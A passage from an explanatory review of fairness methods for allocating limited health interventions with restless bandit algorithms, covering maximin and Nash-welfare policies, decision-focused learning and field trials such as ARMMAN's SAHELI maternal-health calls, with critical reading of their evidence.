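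The third simulation followed 300 diabetes patients in six groups defined by age and sex, with 75 interventions a month. When the only goal was healthy blood sugar, maximin made results 1.5 times more equal while barely reducing the total benefit. When staying in the programme counted as much as healthy blood sugar, it made them 2.5 times more equal. The researchers used insurance claims to estimate how patients progressed without interventions, but they had no public data on how well interventions worked. They assumed that responding to one raised a patient's chance of reaching healthy blood sugar by 25 percent in the youngest age group, 50 percent in the middle one and 75 percent in the oldest, so part of the inequality that maximin reduced came from their own assumptions.

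The same team extended the diabetes model in *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes* (2024), letting patients join gradually and checking their results after a year. The fair policies reduced the differences between the six groups by up to 85 percent compared with the policy that maximizes total benefit. For 200 of 300 patients to reach healthy blood sugar, the programme would need about 30 interventions a month under either total benefit or Nash welfare, about 45 under maximin, and up to 100 under rules resembling current practice, which simply favour patients with high blood sugar.

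When the researchers changed one group so that interventions barely helped it, maximin again gave that group too many, and every other group did worse. Nash welfare did as well in total as the usual policy. Verily Life Sciences and Google Health sponsored the study, and each author worked for one of them. The results still need to be tested with real patients.

### How much the theory guarantees

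Killian and colleagues prove a limit on how far their upper bound can be from a group's true result. If each person can contribute at most 1 per step, the error is less than

(N − b)H

where N is the number of people, b the number of interventions per step and H the number of steps. With 100 people, 20 interventions and 20 steps, this is 1,600, and the largest possible result is only 2,000. If calls reach one person in 200, as in mMitra, the limit is 99.5 percent of the largest possible result, which guarantees almost nothing. The proof also assumes that everyone behaves in the same way and starts in the same state. The true error may well be small, but the evidence for that comes from simulations.

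The correction for group size relies on the conjecture that if a group becomes four times as large, with similar members and four times the budget, its total benefit will also be about four times as large. Killian and colleagues report that this held well in all their experiments. It is least likely to hold for very small groups. If a group of five gets one call a week, three members may need it in one week and none in the next, while in a large group such variations tend to cancel out.

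The adjustable rule that Rahmattalabi and colleagues proposed for social networks weights each group by its size, which suggests a way to avoid the conjecture. In the example with groups of 10 and 40, setting α to 0 also gives two interventions to the small group and eight to the large one, without copying.

A more practical weakness is that the method assumes each person's behaviour with and without help is already known. If a programme underestimates how well a group responds, even a fair formula will give that group the wrong budget.

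How much fairness reduces the total benefit also depends on how different people are. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) rank policies by a weighted sum of people's results in which worse results count for more. They prove that if everyone has the same prospects and responds in the same way, a policy that maximizes the total is also as fair as possible, provided it treats people in the same position alike. People's expected results are then equal, though some will still be luckier than others.

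### Choosing between the goals

Researchers still disagree about whether fairness should apply to the help people receive or to the results. Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, apply it to results in systems such as charging stations for electric cars, where each car leaves at a set time. Each class of customers has a target for the share of jobs completed, and a class that falls behind its target gets higher priority. In their simulations, this treated the classes more equally than guaranteeing each a share of charging time, and it reduced profit less when the station had more chargers.

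Targets for results can be impossible to meet, though. Sharma and Meshram use an example to show how the Whittle index neglects a disadvantaged class. Each of that class's jobs needs at least seven time slots but has at most five, so no schedule could complete any of them.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, with Tambe as a co-author, don't choose one goal at all. They use a family of averages called power means:

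M(p) = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average, so the best policy has the largest total. As p approaches 0, it becomes the nth root of the product, which gives maximum Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest result, which gives maximin. The adjustable rule for social networks belongs to the same family but also weights groups by size.

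In the example with two units of budget, the plan that gives results of 1 and 12 scores highest when p is above about 0.58. The plan that gives 3 and 8 is best when p is between about −0.82 and 0.58, and the plan that gives 5 and 4 is best when p is lower. These three plans therefore cover every value of p. If a manager accepts 75 percent of the best possible score, the plan that gives 3 and 8 alone is enough for every value of p.

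Kim and colleagues find such small sets of policies, which they call portfolios, for much harder problems. Their algorithm starts with a very low p and finds the best policy for it. It then raises p until this policy is no longer guaranteed to reach the required percentage of the best score, finds a new policy for that p, and repeats this until p reaches 1. They prove a limit on the portfolio's size that doesn't depend on the number of groups.

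In a health example, three policies were enough to meet a 60 percent requirement. Staff could compare how each policy affected people of different ages and education levels, which is easier than choosing a value of p. But 60 percent is a loose requirement because the best policy in the portfolio could still be 40 percent worse than the ideal one by the manager's own standard.

Fairness can also concern the people who deliver the help. *Fairness for Workers Who Pull the Arms* (Biswas, Killian and colleagues, 2023), also co-written by Tambe, presents a method for balancing the workloads of staff such as park rangers. In larger simulations, the method improved fairness by up to 375 percent with a 6 percent loss of benefit.

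In all these methods, whoever runs the programme chooses the goal. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, propose giving everyone affected an equal voice in the decision instead. In their experiments, this did little to reduce total benefit or equality, while policies that aimed for either one gave some people less of a voice than others.

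## Do fair methods hold up when behaviour must be predicted and programmes are real?

Even the maximin and Nash-welfare methods of Killian and colleagues can go wrong in a real programme, which has to predict how people will respond to help.

Suppose a programme has 40 calls to divide between two groups of 100 mothers. Without calls, 30 mothers in group A and 20 in group B would listen. In both groups, every two calls gain one listener on average. Maximin fairness gives ten calls to A and 30 to B, and each group ends up with 35 listeners. But suppose the model wrongly predicts that every call to B gains a listener. The software then gives each group 20 calls, for a predicted 40 listeners in each. Group A reaches 40 but B reaches only 30, so the gap is still ten listeners, the same as without calls.

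The opposite mistake can also hurt B, but under a different rule. If the model predicts that B needs four calls to gain one listener, a system that maximizes the total gives B no calls, while maximin gives it all 40. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Decision Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) therefore treats both prediction and allocation as possible sources of unfairness and tries to address them together.

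Mistakes like these are likely when few people in a group have ever received help. For the first trial with ARMMAN, described in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) sorted past records of 4,238 women into 40 clusters. A few clusters had no usable data on what happened after a call, so the team filled in the missing numbers using a rule of thumb.

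ARMMAN went on to use a system called SAHELI. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports that its predictions of how women would behave without a call were off by 0.40 on average. That is a large error for a probability, since always guessing 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. Adding data on women's first six weeks of listening reduced the error only to 0.37. The team kept the version that used only background facts because it spread women more evenly across clusters, which they called more "equitable". The word here describes the sizes of the clusters, not who gets help.

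### Training a model for the decisions it leads to

In the usual two-stage approach, a model learns to predict as accurately as possible, and software then uses its predictions to calculate Whittle indices. But the more accurate model doesn't always lead to the better decision. Suppose a call would add 0.30 to one woman's chance of listening and 0.25 to another's. Predictions of 0.26 and 0.28 are nearly right but would send the call to the second woman, who benefits less, while predictions of 0.50 and 0.40 are far off but would send it to the first.

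Decision-focused learning trains the model for the quality of the decisions instead. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed a version for restless bandits. The software predicts, calculates the Whittle indices, chooses whom to call, and estimates from past records how much listening those choices would have produced. It then adjusts the model to raise that estimate. To find the right adjustment, it multiplies the effects along the chain:

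dR/dw = dR/dπ × dπ/dI × dI/dP × dP/dw

Here w stands for the model's internal settings, P for its predictions, I for the Whittle indices, π for the choice of whom to call and R for the estimated listening.

A model trained this way to maximise total listening can still be a poor guide to dividing calls fairly between groups. Predictions of 0.50 and 0.40 put the two women in the right order, which is enough to decide who gets one call. A fair division also requires knowing how large the gains are, as the example with groups A and B shows.

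*Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which Tambe co-authored, presents a method that simultaneously learns how people behave and how much of the budget each group should get. The model is therefore trained to make predictions that lead to fairer plans. Verma and colleagues report that this greatly improved equity with little loss of total benefit, on both artificial data and large real-world datasets. Nobody has yet used the method to decide who gets a call. If past records contain very few calls to a group, an estimate of what calls would do for that group will be unreliable however the model is trained.

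### Penalizing an unrepresentative list

Singh, Tambe and Taneja, in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, take a simpler approach. They compare the people the software selects with the whole population and add a penalty when the two differ. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is group i's share of the people selected and qᵢ its share of the population. D is zero when every group's shares match and grows as they move apart.

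Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the mothers and everyone else 80 percent. If the minority gets 20 percent of the calls, D is 0. If it gets 10 percent, D is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.04. If it gets 5 percent, D is about 0.09.

The penalty also applies when a group gets more than its share. If the minority gets 40 percent of the calls, D is about 0.10, so giving a group twice its share counts as slightly worse than giving it a quarter of its share. That makes sense if the goal is equality of allocation, but it would be a poor fit for ARMMAN, which wants calls to favour women with low incomes and little education. The evidence so far is initial results on an existing dataset.

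### What the trials with mothers compared

The field trials tested software that used none of these fairness methods. ARMMAN counts a woman as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one recorded message for more than 30 seconds. Engagement tends to fall over time, so the researchers measured how much of this decline the health workers' calls prevented.

| Study | How the software chose women to call | Women | Share of lost engagement prevented, compared with no calls |
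|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 trial | Highest Whittle indices | 23,003 in three groups | 32% |
| 2021 trial | Rotation | Same trial | 5% |
| Later trial | Whittle indices, two-stage predictions | 9,000 in three groups | 10% |
| Later trial | Whittle indices, decision-focused learning | Same trial | 31% |
| Deployed system, 2022 | Highest Whittle indices | 5,000, plus as many without calls | 30.5% |

The 2021 trial, by Mate and colleagues, matters most for fairness because it tested rotation, a form of equality of allocation. For seven weeks, health workers called about 225 women a week in both the Whittle group and the rotation group, while a third group got no extra calls. Women in any group could still request a call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up. If the programme made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the Whittle group and the group without extra calls would arise by chance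 about 4 percent of the time. For the gap between the Whittle and rotation groups, the figure is about 10 percent, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually require.

The test of rotation was also short. If the three groups were the same size, seven weeks of calls would have reached only about a fifth of the women in the rotation group.

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective on the five-year project, describes the later trial. Health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks in each of two groups of 3,000 women. A group without calls had 1,765 weekly losses of engagement. Compared with that group, decision-focused learning prevented 560 losses and two-stage predictions prevented 181. Even with decision-focused learning, it took about three calls to keep one woman listening for one more week. The two-stage approach did much worse here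 than in 2021, so the size of the benefit seems to vary a lot from trial to trial. Health workers called 10 percent of each group that received calls every week, about 20 times the share they can call in the full programme.

### Who gained from the deployed system

ARMMAN began using SAHELI in April 2022. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, followed 5,000 women for three months and compared them with a similar group whom nobody called. On average, women in the SAHELI group listened for 12 more seconds in total. This equals 46 percent of the listening time the other group lost, so SAHELI prevented nearly half of the decline. The paper instead describes it as a 46 percent increase in exposure to the messages.

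The average includes thousands of women who never got a call. The quarter of women who had listened least beforehand gained 39 seconds, more than any other quarter. This is the best field evidence that maximizing the total can help the people doing worst.

The retrospective counts 350,000 mothers as having benefited, but health workers could have made only about 170,000 calls by the summer of 2025. At least half of these mothers therefore never got a call, so the figure must include everyone the software considered.

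### An audit instead of a fairness rule

SAHELI had no fairness constraint. The team only checked afterwards who was getting the calls, and found that they went disproportionately to poorer and less educated women, as Taneja and Tambe described in 2022. Women who were illiterate or had very little schooling made up 2.8 percent of those enrolled and 5.5 percent of those called. Households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30 percent of those enrolled and almost 40 percent of those called. ARMMAN wanted this result, but the software did not guarantee it. In their 2022 paper, Verma and colleagues leave building such priorities into the objective to future work.

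The comparison covers education and income but not language, although ARMMAN records each woman's preferred language. The audit also predates the switch to decision-focused learning, and the retrospective contains no new comparison. A new model can rank women differently, so the old result may no longer hold.

One rule did spread the calls out, though for a different reason. In early tests, a first call got 30 percent of women who weren't listening to start, but a repeat call three weeks later did so for only 20 percent. The team therefore made women wait 12 weeks between calls, and later versions allowed each woman only one. These limits keep the software from choosing the same people every week, as happened in the simulation of tuberculosis care, but they don't guarantee anyone a call, because there are still far too few.

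### Women the software doesn't consider

This kind of audit can compare only women who have enrolled, and women without access to a phone can't enrol. The retrospective argues that low-cost phones make the programme feasible, and cites an official figure that about 83 percent of India's population has wireless service. But a national average is weak evidence of how many poor mothers have access to a phone, and some of those who enrol share one. In a follow-up survey of families called a year earlier, four of the 134 people who remembered the call said they hadn't asked their wife whether it had helped.

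SAHELI also skips women who haven't listened to any message for six weeks, because many of their numbers are wrong or out of service. That saves calls, but it may exclude women who rarely get to use the family phone. A study of women who joined in late 2023 used a similar rule to remove inactive women, which reduced the number from 34,453 to 19,970, a drop of 42 percent. A fair budget for the remaining women would not help those who were removed.

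Mate and colleagues report that women consented, in writing and digitally, to receive both messages and calls. The SAHELI papers add that ARMMAN records consent at each stage in a language the community chooses, and that Google's models receive only anonymized data.

### From listening to health

More listening is useful only if it changes what mothers know or do. In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) reported that mothers in the AI group understood health topics better. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), a team with many of the same researchers, judged that evidence inconclusive in *Beyond Listenership*, the follow-up study of women who joined in late 2023.

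They randomly divided the women into two groups and had the software pick women from each. Health workers called only the women picked from one group, and those picked from the other served as the comparison. Listening rose by 3.6 percent among the women who received calls and fell by 8.5 percent in the comparison group. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to later surveyed about 1,550 mothers.

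Among women who had joined in October or November, 30.6 percent of the called group were still taking calcium after giving birth, against 24.4 percent of the comparison group. For iron, the figures were 28.3 and 23.4 percent. Among women who joined in December, the two groups did not differ significantly, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to these women already listening more.

These results are encouraging but weaker than the paper suggests. The paper compares 22 survey scores, so about one would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance. Only two passed, and the iron score was not one of them. The called group also included only women who had answered the health worker's call, about 77 percent of those chosen, while the comparison group included women who might not have answered if called. Everyone in the survey had answered the interviewer's call, which reduces this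 problem but probably doesn't remove it.

The other significant result was about birth weight. The score counted how many participants reported a weight of at least 2.5 kilograms, so the groups differed in their babies' reported weights. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this difference as better knowledge, but 99 percent of both groups said they knew their baby's weight.

The study compared calls with no calls, so it did not test a fairness rule. It also did not break down its results by income or education.

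### Peer leaders among homeless young people

The field evidence on social networks has the same gap. In *Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth Experiencing Homelessness*, Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2021) enrolled 713 young people at drop-in centres in a large American city. Software chose the peer leaders in one group, the most popular young people were the leaders in another, and a third group had none. Only the group with software-chosen leaders showed statistically significant reductions in key behaviours that spread HIV.

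The trial is good evidence that choosing seeds by algorithm can work in practice. But the software was designed to maximize the total effect, so the trial doesn't show how diversity constraints or maximin would have performed.

### Turning stated priorities into rewards

A programme that wants to favour certain people can also change what the software counts as a benefit. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this with a language model, much like the tool Tambe described at the World Bank. The model writes the reward function as code and revises it based on simulated results. The team demonstrated this only in simulations of ARMMAN's programme.

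Favouring one group can take calls away from another that nobody mentioned. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) address this in *Balancing Act* by having the language model propose several reward functions and a separate program choose between them. That program compares the effects on different groups using a rule the user picks in advance, so the trade-off doesn't depend on the language model's judgement. The tests of this method were also simulations. A follow-up, *PRIORITY2REWARD* (2025), applies the idea to health workers' preferences. The 2026 retrospective lists steering by language model as research that grew out of SAHELI, not as part of the deployed system.

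Changing the rewards doesn't correct errors in the predictions. Suppose a call would add 0.3 to a poor mother's chance of listening, but the model predicts 0.1. For a better-off mother, it correctly predicts 0.25. If a manager doubles the reward for poor mothers, the poor mother's call scores only 0.2, so the better-off mother still gets the call. With an accurate prediction, the poor mother would have got it even without the doubled reward.
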